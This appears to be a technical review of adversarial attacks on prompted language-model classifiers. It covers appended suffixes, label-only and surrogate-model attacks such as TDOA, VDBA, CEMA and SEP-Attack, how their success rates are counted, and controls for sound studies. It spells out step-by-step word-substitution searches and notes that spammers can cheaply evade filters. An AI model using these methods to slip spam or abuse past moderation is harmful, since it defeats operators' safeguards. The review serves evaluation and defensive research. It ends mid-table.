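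Hu and colleagues report that twelve attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, a similar overall figure. But those attacks adapted to each question, and some edited the answer options, so the two figures measure different things.

Some suffixes also worked on other tasks. One was found on full scientific papers, where Jev had to say whether a paper was about computer science. It flipped 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets, where the tasks included deciding whether a news item was about sports or a patent was about chemistry. Each result comes from only 20 documents, but rates this high can't be chance. Oddly, the same suffix flipped only half of the unseen documents in its own dataset. Its success on other datasets was exceptional, since an average of 18% of documents flipped across all 72 pairs of datasets.

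The suffixes don't seem to work as instructions. None of them contains a request for a label, and the most effective ones resemble a second question placed after the document. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the words, no documents flipped. When the word for the negative answer was replaced with its opposite, only 3% flipped, and deleting one particular word that requested nothing cut the rate to 4%. Reversing the label in an instruction should only remove the request for the wrong answer, and an instruction should keep working when its wording is lightly changed.

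Warning Jev not to follow instructions in the text made the suffixes more effective overall. They flipped 155 of the 264 documents with the warning and 122 in a repeat test without it. The warning helped on some datasets, but on others it happened to contain words that completed the pattern.

This dependence on exact wording also limits the attack. Jev can answer the same question as a true-or-false statement or as a choice between named options. On the five datasets whose suffixes shared the most common pattern, suffixes found for the true-or-false form never flipped an answer in the named-options form. A new search on two of these datasets found suffixes that flipped the named-options answer on 22 of 60 documents. An attacker who doesn't know which form an operator uses may therefore need more than one suffix.

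### Whether labels would have been enough

The *FlipJev* search depended on score access. On the documents it attacked, the wrong answer usually started with a probability below 0.1, and the label changes only when that probability passes 0.5. A suffix that raises the probability from 0.03 to 0.08 is therefore useful only to an attacker who sees the scores.

Liu and colleagues also made random edits to three emails without using feedback. In 1,500 queries per email, the probability of the wrong answer never rose above 0.07, so an attacker with label-only access would have seen only correct labels. Because the original words have to stay, the attacker can't use the usual solution of starting from a badly damaged text and repairing it, and would first have to find a suffix that works.

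But random edits to one starting text are a very crude search. An attacker could instead test each suffix on many documents, including some that are hard to classify, and use the number of labels that change as a rough score. On the emails, the starting text alone flipped 2 of 30 labels, so the score would have started above zero. On the nine other datasets it flipped none, so the attacker would first have had to find documents whose labels were easier to flip. Liu and colleagues did not test this kind of search.

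The case that label-only access would be enough is stronger for notes that name a label. Yao and colleagues built 840 possible notes from handwritten parts, such as a claim of authority and a demand for confidence, and searched them using the probabilities the models returned. After scoring 32 to 50 notes per model, they found one that produced the attacker's label on 78% of new articles with Jev and one that did so on 95% with Microsoft-Decision-1. An attacker who sees only labels could try all 840 notes on five articles each, which takes 4,200 queries. A note that works on 78% of articles has a 0.22⁵ chance, or about 0.05%, of failing on all five, so the attacker would almost certainly see it work at least once.

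An attacker may not need to search through the operator's service. A spammer can search through their own Jev account and then use the suffix on a site that shows only labels, or nothing. The nine searches for shared suffixes cost about $27 in total. If the spammer knows that a site runs Jev and guesses the form of the answer, hiding the scores from the public gives the site little protection against this attack.

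## Whether a counted success is a real error

Most of the success rates given so far count changed labels. A changed label is a real error only if the old label was right, the new one is wrong and the edit caused the change. A counted success can therefore be spurious in four ways:

1. The edit changed the true label, so the classifier was right to change its answer.
2. The original text was borderline, or the dataset gave it the wrong label.
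3. The classifier gives different labels to the same text on repeated calls and might have returned the new one without any edit.
4. The new answer is an out-of-set label that means the same as the old one.

The first also inflates transfer rates, since any accurate model should change its answer when the true label changes.

### Labels that differ only in wording

Wang and colleagues count an attack as a success if the label changes, with no other condition, and they describe no step that maps "happy" to "joy" before the comparison. Taken literally, their rule also counts a refusal as a success. They don't report how many of their successes were of this kind, so the share could be negligible or large.

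They could have checked this fairly easily, because their attack relies on fine labels such as "joy" and "love" belonging to a broader category, here positive emotion. They could also have reported how many successes changed the broader category. That count would exclude "happy" for "joy", as well as a move from "positive" to "very positive" on SST5, where the right grade is often debatable. It would be a lower limit on the number of real errors, since a change from "joy" to "love" can also be a real error.

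As Wang and colleagues write it, the rule also compares the model's answers before and after the edit with each other, not with the true label. They don't mention removing texts that the model got wrong before the edit. If those texts stayed in, an edit that changed GPT-4o's label from wrong to right would count as a successful attack.

### Why similarity scores are weak evidence

Many studies rely on semantic similarity to show that an edit kept the meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how encoders handle the word "not". In one example, nine encoders scored a close paraphrase and a negated version of the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" for similarity to the original. The paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight encoders scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored the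 two equally. The encoders did better on a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar, but they still failed to score the paraphrase higher in 23% of cases.

A negation can be even harder to detect from similarity scores in longer texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants that "may be available". The similarity was 0.96 after the harmless addition of "very well" and 0.98 after a negation.

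Cao's explanation is that encoders give more weight to topic and sentence structure than to negation. To see how this affects five-grade sentiment, suppose a toy encoder describes each sentence with two numbers. The first is 10 for every sentence about this film, and the second is the sentiment, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Sentence | True label | Vector | Cosine with the original |
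|---|---|---|---|
| The second half is good. (original) | Positive | (10, 1) | 1 |
| The second half is very good. | Very positive | (10, 2) | 0.995 |
| The second half is okay. | Neutral | (10, 0) | 0.995 |
| The second half is not good. | Negative | (10, −1) | 0.980 |
| The second half is awful. | Very negative | (10, −2) | 0.956 |

One word is enough to move the sentence to any of the other four grades, and the similarity never falls below 0.95. Wang and colleagues set their threshold at 0.94, and their altered SST5 reviews averaged about 0.97. Real encoders are more complicated than this one, and these scores don't show that the reviews changed grade, but they can't rule it out either.

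A low similarity score doesn't prove that the meaning changed either. Sultana and colleagues' attack turned a spam message asking people to call a number into a billing notice with the same number, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.29. Two sentences that called a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure" scored 0.82. GPT-4o rated this opposite pair 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

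Some evidence supports automatic scores. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a comparison of attacks, found that its similarity score generally agreed with human ratings of how well the attacks preserved meaning. Retraining can also help, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large improvements on negation tests after fine-tuning an encoder on examples written by a language model. But an average over many texts can rank attacks correctly without reliably showing whether a particular text now means the opposite.

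### What human readers found

The best-known human evaluations come from the period when the targets were trained classifiers. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the edits made by two word-level attacks preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. One of TextFooler's successes changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, as many readers would have.

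Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits. A replacement word needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and the altered sentence needed at least 0.98 to the original sentence. They also added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Strict limits also reject harmless edits, so this drop doesn't show that most of the earlier successes were invalid. The limit on individual words mattered most, and without it the success rate rose back to 53–87%. That limit uses word vectors designed to push antonyms apart, which ordinary sentence encoders don't do.

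The same study found that looser limits can make a new attack look better than it is. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but under the same limits, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's (95.0% against 91.1% with loose limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones).

For misclassification, whether an edit preserves the correct label matters more than whether it preserves the exact meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people read reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. They chose the correct label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones. The figure was 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, not much better than guessing between positive and negative, and 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly below the figure for unaltered texts. Readers can apparently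 often tell whether a review is favourable even when the edits have damaged its meaning. The number of changed words had no effect on how often they chose the correct label, so a low perturbation rate doesn't guarantee validity.

Whether a word swap changes the correct label also depends on the task. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that people's accuracy on TextFooler's texts fell to 71.5% when they had to judge whether two questions had the same meaning. Changing "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer" would hardly affect the sentiment of a review, but it can give two matching questions different meanings.

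Excluding invalid texts can shrink an attack's measured advantage without eliminating it. In a small human check on financial news, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) found that only 59% of the texts from a model fine-tuned to attack kept their label. All the texts from the paraphrasing model it started from kept theirs, but that model succeeded only about an eighth as often. Counting only texts that kept their label, the fine-tuned model still had about 8 × 0.59, or 4.7, times as many successes.

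### Checks with current language models

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label the texts that LBA, their label-only attack, had built against BERT with its smallest query budget.

| Texts | Correct label on originals | Correct label on altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 91.5% | 66.2% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 93.3% | 91.9% |

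Only the short reviews lost much, presumably because they have few other words that show the reviewer's opinion. In a test with a larger query budget, the ten volunteers mentioned earlier chose the original label for a similar share of the altered MR reviews, 70.4%. Guo and colleagues don't report how those volunteers labelled the unaltered reviews, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement the attack caused.

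GPT-4o is a questionable judge here because texts altered to fool BERT may also fool GPT-4o. It would be useless for judging attacks on itself, since it would have mislabelled every successful text and the check would reject nearly all of them. The table's figures probably understate the problem for prompted classifiers, because LBA had to change more words to fool GPT-4o.

Sultana and colleagues attacked prompted classifiers and used a language model to check that each rewrite stayed similar to the original, but the check sometimes failed. Many of Static Deceptor's spam rewrites had shrunk to fragments, yet Llama-3-70B, which was both the target and the similarity checker, gave them high scores. A fragment without the offer or the link may no longer be spam, in which case the classifier was right to let it through. The researchers recommend using GPT-4o as the checker instead.

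GPT-4o's stricter scoring doesn't fully settle whether a counted success is a real error. In one example that Sultana and colleagues print, Dynamic Deceptor's instruction writer instructed the rewriter to remove any hateful or offensive language from a tweet and make it respectful. The rewriter replaced an insult with "this person", so a classifier that no longer calls the tweet offensive is arguably correct. In another example, the false claim that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee became the claim that he had supported it, which needs its own fact-check.

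The spam rewrites often had placeholders in place of links and phone numbers. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer could put the details back in, but the classifier was never tested on the restored messages, and a suspicious link might be what makes it answer "spam".

### Answers that change without an edit

A model can return different probabilities for identical requests even when no randomness is requested. Servers usually process many requests together, and the other requests in the batch can affect how the calculations are rounded. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows GPT-4.1's output probabilities fluctuating over two weeks when the prompt was the single letter "x".

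These small differences mostly matter for borderline texts. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small classifiers and varied how they ran them. Changes that affected only the arithmetic flipped a label only when the top two labels were nearly tied. Switching to less precise arithmetic flipped about 1% of labels in one type of classifier and none in another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that in language models the variation is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline texts are probably also the ones whose true label people dispute, so the second and third kinds of spurious success will often overlap.

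Random sampling of the output adds variation, and model size may matter too. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found low consistency when small models answered the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly.

A search makes the problem worse because it makes many calls and stops at the first wrong label. Suppose the classifier mislabels every unaltered text on 2% of calls. After 50 calls, the chance of at least one wrong label is

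1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

An attack that did nothing would then appear to succeed on almost two thirds of the texts. But an average of 2% could also mean that 4% of texts get a wrong label half the time and the rest never do, in which case the same attack would appear to succeed on only about 4%. Researchers can't distinguish these situations from an overall flip rate, so they have to repeat the calls for each text.

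Random variation also appears in published results. When Sultana and colleagues raised GPT-4o's similarity threshold from 5 to 7, which should make success harder, the success rate on SMS spam rose from 48.5% to 51.5%. They attribute this to differences in the model's output between queries.

### Correcting a count of 100

Suppose a study attacks 250 texts that a classifier labelled correctly and counts 100 successes, a rate of 40%. Suppose also that readers choose the original label for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of unaltered ones, as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey.

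Subtracting all 28 texts that the readers relabelled would be too harsh, because readers also disagree with the label on 11% of unaltered texts. If there are two possible labels and readers make mistakes equally often with both, the share v of altered texts that kept their true label satisfies

0.7186 = 0.8878v + 0.1122(1 − v).

This gives v = 0.78, so 22 of the 100 successes are invalid. This estimate assumes that the invalid texts switched to the other label. If they instead became ambiguous and readers split evenly on them, 0.5 replaces 0.1122 in the formula and the number of invalid successes rises to 44.

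Next, the researchers submit each of the 250 originals unaltered, as many times as the attack queried the classifier for that text. Suppose 10 get a wrong label at least once. Up to 10 of the 100 successes could have happened without any edit. If none of these are among the 22 invalid texts, 68 successes remain after both groups are removed. If invalid texts are as common among the 10 as among the rest, about 2 are in both groups and 70 remain, for a corrected success rate of 70/250, or 28%.

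The 28% is not an estimate for any real system, because the figure for unstable answers is invented and the human figures come from attacks on a trained classifier. Researchers would also have to subtract successes in which the model only replaced a label with a synonym, but they can count those directly by reading the replies.

### Controls for a sound study

- Submit each original text repeatedly, with as many calls as the attack will use, and report separately on texts whose label varies. Submit each successful text several more times too, as the *FlipJev* search did with its suffixes.
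- Make random edits of the same size, using the same synonym lists and the same number of tries. If random edits flip 15% of labels and the attack flips 40%, the search accounts for the other 25 points. The random flips can still be real errors, but they show that the classifier is fragile, not that the attack is clever.
- Have several people label a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, using the same category definitions as the classifier. They shouldn't know which texts are altered or see both versions of the same one. Asking how "similar" two versions are is a poor substitute, because Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words.
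- Decide before the attack which out-of-set labels count as synonyms, and report refusals and unreadable replies separately from wrong labels.
- If a language model has to do the judging, choose one that is neither the target nor the attacker, and first test it on negated sentences and fragments.
- Compare attacks under the same limits on similarity, changed words and queries.

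## Training a surrogate model from a few labels

A label-only search usually uses all its queries on one text and starts over with the next. An attacker with many texts can instead submit a few texts, record the target model's labels and train a surrogate model on them to predict how the target labels texts of that kind. The surrogate runs on the attacker's own computer and returns a probability for every class, so the attacker can test every word and synonym on it and send the target only the finished text.

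This works only if the edits transfer, and a surrogate trained on a few dozen labels won't imitate GPT-4o closely. The attacks therefore usually sort texts into two or three broad classes and train the surrogate to recognise those, which is easier. This assumes that a text pushed out of its broad class will also lose its specific label. For example, if an edit moves a message from the positive emotions to the negative ones, the classifier should no longer label it "joy".

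Three of the four text attacks covered here share a first author, Wenqiang Wang, and some co-authors. All three use the same two datasets, SST5 and Emotion (the Twitter messages with six emotion labels), so they don't confirm each other as independent studies would.

### The Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack, step by step

Wang and colleagues designed the Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack (TDOA) for classifiers that sometimes return out-of-set labels.

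1. The attacker submits 50 of the texts to be attacked, unaltered, and records whatever labels come back. These are the auxiliary texts.
2. The encoder T5 turns each text and its label into two embeddings, and the attacker joins them into one long list of numbers.
3. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the 50 lists into three groups. The group becomes the text's coarse class.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate, a transformer with 12 layers, to predict the coarse class from the text alone.
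5. For each text to be attacked, the attacker finds the farthest class. This is the class whose auxiliary texts have an average embedding with the lowest cosine similarity to the text.
6. The attacker deletes each word in turn and checks how the surrogate's probability for the farthest class changes.
7. Starting with the word that matters most, the attacker replaces each word with the synonym that raises this probability the most.
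8. The replacements stop when the surrogate's class changes or the semantic similarity to the original falls to 0.94. The attacker then submits the result.

Joining the embeddings in step 2 is what deals with out-of-set labels. K-means compares two texts by squared distance, which for joined lists is simply a sum:

distance² = (distance between texts)² + (distance between labels)²

If the encoder places "happy" close to "joy", a text that GPT-4o labelled "happy" lands near the texts it labelled "joy". The attacker doesn't need to know which labels the operator allowed.

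The score for a word w in step 6 is

PS(w) = P(far | text without w) − P(far | text).

The attacker can score words and test replacements on the surrogate without querying the target. Suppose the surrogate gives the farthest class a probability of 0.06 for the invented review with the thin plot, old jokes and charming leads. Removing "charming" raises the probability to 0.21, so the word scores 0.15. Removing "smiling" raises it to 0.13, for a score of 0.07, and removing "two" leaves it at 0.06, for a score of 0. The attacker starts with "charming" because it has the highest score. If "cute" in its place raises the probability to 0.12 and "quaint" raises it to 0.24, the attacker uses "quaint" and moves on to "smiling".

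The stopping rule is loose. As Wang and colleagues write it, the submitted text is the first version to meet either condition, so it may have just dropped below 0.94 without fooling even the surrogate. The farthest class only sets the direction of the search, which ends as soon as the surrogate's label changes at all.

With 50 texts in batches of 32, the surrogate gets two updates per pass through the data, or six over three passes. That is far too few to train a 12-layer transformer from scratch, so the surrogate presumably starts as a pretrained model such as BERT-base, which has the same number of layers and the same width.

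### Results on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Wang and colleagues compared TDOA with five earlier attacks. TDOA-1 submits one finished text, and TDOA-5 submits five candidates and succeeds if any of them works. The cells give success rates, and the last column gives the average number of queries per text.

| Attack | Emotion, GPT-4o | Emotion, GPT-4.1 | SST5, GPT-4o | SST5, GPT-4.1 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
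| Stated confidence | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% | 12–17 |
| Emoti-Attack | 49.9% | 46.0% | 49.6% | 45.3% | 9–10 |
| HQA-Attack | 32.4% | 32.4% | 36.3% | 32.4% | 7 |
| LeapAttack | 30.3% | 29.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 7 |
| LimeAttack | 23.1% | 24.9% | 31.1% | 30.5% | 25–26 |
| TDOA-1 | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% | 1 |
| TDOA-5 | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% | 5 |

TDOA-5 has the best result in every column, though on SST5 with GPT-4o it beats stated confidence by only half a point. TDOA-1 does worse than stated confidence in every column, and on SST5 with GPT-4o it also does worse than HQA-Attack and LeapAttack. But it needs only one query per text.

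The comparison with the label-only searches is not very demanding, because every baseline averaged fewer than 30 queries per text. Seven queries barely cover the random word substitutions that HQA-Attack and LeapAttack start with, and other studies allow them 100 to 1,000. Some of the baseline figures also look wrong. For GPT-4.1, HQA-Attack's success rate, similarity and query count are identical on both datasets, and so are LeapAttack's, so one dataset's numbers are probably a copying error.

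TDOA-1 did better against GPT-4.1 than against the older GPT-4o, by 9.5 points on Emotion and 18.8 on SST5. Wang and colleagues don't explain why. GPT-4.1 doesn't seem to be easier to fool in general, since HQA-Attack, LeapAttack and Emoti-Attack did no better against it.

All these rates may include changes from one synonym to another.

### Why five candidates don't reach 93%

On the Emotion texts, one candidate fools GPT-4o 40.8% of the time. If five candidates each had that chance, independently of the others, the probability that at least one works would be

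1 − (1 − 0.408)⁵ ≈ 93%.

The actual rate was 63.7%. The gap is similar in the other three tests:

| Test | One candidate | Five, if independent | Five, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, GPT-4o | 40.8% | 93% | 63.7% |
| Emotion, GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 97% | 75.2% |
| SST5, GPT-4o | 32.0% | 85% | 56.1% |
| SST5, GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 97% | 80.7% |

With GPT-4o on Emotion, the top candidate failed on 59.2% of all texts. At least one of the other four candidates succeeded on 39% of those failures, or 22.9% of all texts. Four independent tries would produce that result if each had a success rate of about 11.5%. In the other tests, the equivalent rate is between 10% and 21%.

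One possible explanation is that the candidates come from the same surrogate and probably share many of their edits, so when one fails on a text, the others tend to fail too. Another is that the later candidates are weaker, because the attacker submits the best one first. The success rate of each candidate on its own would distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report only the totals. Random variation in the model's answers may also account for some of the gain from one candidate to five.

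### Clusters, the farthest class and the embeddings

Wang and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time. More clusters raised the success rate and lowered the similarity:

| Clusters | Average success rate | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.0% | 0.976 |
| 3 | 43.5% | 0.970 |
| 4 | 50.4% | 0.947 |

Their explanation is that with more clusters, the farthest one lies farther from the original meaning. That would make the attack stronger but also make the edit more likely to change the correct label. They chose three clusters as a compromise.

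When the attack did not target the farthest class, its average success fell from 45.5% to 37.1%, and the altered texts stayed slightly closer to the originals, with similarity rising from 0.969 to 0.978. The 45.5% matches the average for the Emotion texts alone, so this test probably left out SST5. The attack did much worse with Claude as the surrogate instead of the trained model.

The choice of encoder made little difference. Success rates were between 40% and 50% with T5, two other pretrained models and one-hot encoding, and none was consistently better than the others. The choice of clustering method made no consistent difference either.

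The result for one-hot encoding is a problem for the theory behind the attack. This encoding makes every label equally far from every other, so "happy" is no closer to "joy" than "anger" is. If the attack succeeded because the clusters recover broad emotional categories, removing that information should have hurt it. The surrogate may instead be finding words that sway almost any sentiment classifier, such as "charming", without learning much about how GPT-4o in particular assigns labels. Replacing the same words with random synonyms would help to distinguish these explanations, but none of the baselines does that.

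### Counting the auxiliary queries

With the 50 auxiliary queries included, the average cost of TDOA-1 for N texts is

(50 + N) / N queries per text.

TDOA-1 averages 51 queries per text when the attacker has one text, about as many as the label-only attack LBA is allowed in total on a short review. The average falls to 6 for ten texts and 1.05 for a thousand. With nine or more texts, TDOA-1 makes fewer queries in total than a search that takes seven per text.

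The surrogate attack does even better when measured by queries per success. With a thousand Emotion texts and GPT-4o as the target, TDOA-1 would need 1,050 queries for 408 successes, or about 2.6 per success. TDOA-5 would need up to 5,050 queries for 637 successes, or up to about 7.9 per success. HQA-Attack needed about 21 queries per success, and the attack using stated confidence needed about 29. TDOA-1 therefore suits a spammer whose messages are interchangeable, while TDOA-5 suits someone who needs as many texts as possible from a fixed set to pass.

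The auxiliary queries are also less conspicuous than an ordinary search, because fifty different posts look more like normal traffic than fifty versions of the same post. But the attacker has to see their labels, and the surrogate becomes out of date if the operator changes the categories or the instruction.

### Skipping the labels altogether

In *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) removed the auxiliary queries as well. Their Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack (VDBA) uses only the texts the attacker wants to alter, with no information about how the target labels them.

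The attacker embeds the texts, splits them into two clusters with K-means, and trains a surrogate to predict each text's cluster number, which serves as a made-up label. A small edit to a text near the border between the clusters can change the surrogate's prediction without changing the target's. To deal with these texts, the attacker splits each cluster in two again and trains another surrogate for each split. Three rounds of this give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 surrogates, although the paper reports eight.

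Five existing attacks, which replace words or alter characters, then run against each surrogate. This produces dozens of candidates for every text. The attacker drops any candidate with a similarity below 0.85 and any that lowers the surrogate's probability for the original class by less than 0.35. The rest get a score:

score = 3 × (drop in probability) + similarity

Suppose one candidate lowers the probability by 0.60 and has a similarity of 0.88, and another lowers it by 0.50 and has a similarity of 0.97. Their scores are 2.68 and 2.47, so the attacker submits the first, although it is less similar to the original. With these weights, an extra 0.1 drop in probability outweighs any loss in similarity smaller than 0.3.

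Wang and colleagues ran VDBA against three prompted classifiers and compared it with CT-GAT, an earlier attack that also works without queries.

| Target model | SST5, VDBA | SST5, CT-GAT | Emotion, VDBA | Emotion, CT-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 20.2% | 27.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.9% | 19.9% | 29.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2 | 46.0% | 27.4% | 36.4% | 24.2% |

The models in these tests were instructed to give only the label and to use no label outside the list, which should have reduced the number of answers outside it. However, the instruction as printed misspells two of the SST5 grades as "Negtive" and "Very negtive". If the models were given that spelling, some of the label changes counted on SST5 could be spelling corrections.

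VDBA needs few texts. Wang and colleagues tested this on classifiers fine-tuned for the task. On SST5, an attacker with all 2,210 test reviews had a success rate of 45.0% against a RoBERTa model and 52.1% against a DistilBERT model. With only five reviews, the rates were 36.5% and 45.3%, though the altered texts were less similar to the originals. Each surrogate trains for two passes, so with five reviews it gets at most two updates, too few to learn much. Most of the success in this setting must therefore come from the five attack methods and the pretrained model underneath, not from what the surrogate learned from the clusters.

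In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested how the number of labels affects the result by attacking the SST5 reviews on four RoBERTa classifiers trained on different label sets.

| Training data of the target | Labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank (sentiment) | 3 | 33.8% |
| SST5 (sentiment) | 5 | 45.0% |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 28 | 85.7% |
| TREC6 (types of question) | 6 | 19.4% |

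Among the sentiment and emotion classifiers, attacks succeeded more often on those with finer labels. With 28 emotions, many labels mean almost the same thing, so a small edit is enough to change the choice. This comparison covers only four classifiers, which also differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that success rates on SST5 and Emotion overstate the risk for a filter that only chooses between "spam" and "not spam". The tests of TDOA and VDBA on GPT models include no task of that kind.

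### CEMA and the value of more labels

In *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on a model that does several tasks at once. In their tests on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, they used a single instruction to request an emotion label and translations into French and Chinese. Their attack, CEMA, is meant to spoil all three outputs with one altered text.

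It begins like TDOA but uses 100 auxiliary queries instead of 50. The attacker embeds each text together with everything the target returned, including translations, and splits the results into two clusters. Three existing attack methods then each use a surrogate to produce a candidate, and the attacker keeps the candidates with a similarity of at least 0.8.

CEMA differs most in how it chooses among the candidates. The attacker trains six surrogates, each on a different random 80% of the clustered texts, and submits the candidate that fools the most surrogates. A candidate that fools all six is more likely to fool the target too, because one that fools only a single surrogate probably depends on a quirk of that surrogate's training. Training takes about four minutes per surrogate on a single NVIDIA 3090, a consumer graphics card.

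Unlike the other two, this study includes a simple control on the same models. The control removes the last letter from a random 40% of the words and uses no queries.

| Texts | Target model | Random deletion | CEMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 32.1% |
| Emotion | Claude 3.5 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| SST5 | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 38.6% |
| SST5 | Claude 3.5 | 16.3% | 37.1% |

The search does 18 to 23 points better than crude damage. This is good evidence that the edits matter, but the control isn't a close match. Large models can easily handle missing letters, whereas CEMA also replaces words, so some of the difference may come from the kind of edit rather than the surrogates' guidance.

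More labels clearly helped on small fine-tuned classifiers. These are the success rates on SST5 reviews against two models trained on that dataset:

| Auxiliary queries | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.4% | 59.3% |
| 50 | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| 1,000 | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| 2,000 | 87.6% | 86.5% |

Increasing the number of queries from 10 to 100 added 35 points against DistilBERT, and the next 1,900 added 14. This is evidence against the idea that the surrogate learns almost nothing. But the attacker gets a text along with each label, so the larger training sets could help even if the labels themselves contributed little. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the test on GPT-4o or Claude.

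The auxiliary texts can differ from the ones under attack, so an attacker can collect labels without revealing any of the target texts in advance. The attack then succeeds less often. When the attacker trained on 100 Emotion messages and then attacked SST5 reviews, success fell from 73.6% to 64.0% against DistilBERT and from 75.7% to 59.2% against RoBERTa.

CEMA and VDBA both did best with two clusters, and CEMA did about 12.5 points worse with four on the small models. TDOA did better with more clusters, presumably because it is the only one that targets the farthest class, which gets farther away as clusters are added.

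Wang and colleagues justify using several attack methods with a theorem that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of methods. The theorem is true, but CEMA submits only one candidate, so extra methods help only if the surrogates can pick out one that works. They apparently can to some extent, since going from one method to three raised success by about 30 points on the small models. Wang and colleagues also make a mistake in the proof, where they claim that dependence between methods can only lower the probability that they all fail. Dependence raises that probability when the methods tend to fail on the same texts, as may have happened with TDOA's five candidates.

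They also tested directly whether five attack methods succeed independently of one another. For each pair, they multiplied the two success rates and compared the product with how often both methods succeeded on the same text. The average difference was 0.17 points, which they took as evidence of independence. But positive and negative differences cancel in that average, and individual pairs were off by up to 5 points.

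### How much the target's labels contribute

The three related attacks all have results on GPT-4o, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Attack | Auxiliary queries | Versions submitted per text | SST5 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0 | 1 | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| VDBA | 0 | 1 | 35.4% | 27.7% |
| TDOA-1 | 50 | 1 | 32.0% | 40.8% |
| CEMA | 100 | 1 | 38.6% | 32.1% |
| TDOA-5 | 50 | 5 | 56.1% | 63.7% |

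On SST5, the attacks that submit one version of each text succeed 32% to 39% of the time, and VDBA, which never sees a label, falls in the middle of that range. On Emotion, TDOA did 13 points better than VDBA. The labels TDOA saw may have helped, but the two tests also gave the classifier different instructions. VDBA's instruction ruled out labels outside the given set and TDOA's did not, so a change from "joy" to "happy" was more likely to occur, and to count as a success, in the TDOA test. The attacks also differ in their similarity limits, the number of texts they learn from and the edits they use.

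Auxiliary labels may still help against GPT-4o, but any benefit is hard to see in these results. Submitting five versions of a text instead of one has a much clearer benefit, of 23 to 24 points. An attacker with 50 queries might therefore do better to submit extra versions of the most important texts than to collect auxiliary labels.

### SEP-Attack and a weighted ensemble

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses surrogates already trained for the task. Against large language models, the attacker uses four surrogates (ALBERT, RoBERTa and two older kinds of neural network) that label AG News and Yelp texts with 90% to 96% accuracy. SEP-Attack therefore needs no labels from the target, but it needs a large labelled dataset for the same task. Such datasets exist for film reviews and news topics, but not for the private rules of a particular forum.

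With several surrogates, the attacker has to decide how much each one counts. For a text x with true label y, the combined confidence is

δ(x) = Σ wₙ × [Pₙ(y) − highest Pₙ of any other label],

where wₙ is the weight of surrogate n. A negative value means that the weighted ensemble gets the text wrong. Equal weights are the obvious choice, but nobody knows which surrogate resembles the target most. Liu and colleagues use four different sets of weights, in the hope that one of them suits the target.

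To make sure the sets differ substantially, they draw many at random and select four with a determinantal point process, a method that favours varied selections. It forms a matrix from the dot products of each pair of weight vectors and is more likely to choose a selection if the determinant of its matrix is large. With two surrogates, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are nearly the same and give 0.01, so the method would rarely choose them together.

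For each set of weights, the attacker replaces important words until 20% of the text has changed, then undoes the least useful changes until no more than 15% of the text differs from the original. Changing extra words first means the search can correct a bad early ranking. The attacker repeats this ten times for each of the four sets of weights, which produces 40 candidates.

The attacker then ranks the candidates by how consistently the ensemble still misclassifies them when a changed word is replaced with a close synonym. An error that occurs with only one exact wording probably won't transfer. The attacker sends the ten best candidates to the target, and the attack succeeds if the target mislabels at least one.

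| Target model | AG News, SEP-Attack | AG News, best earlier ensemble attack | Yelp, SEP-Attack | Yelp, best earlier ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
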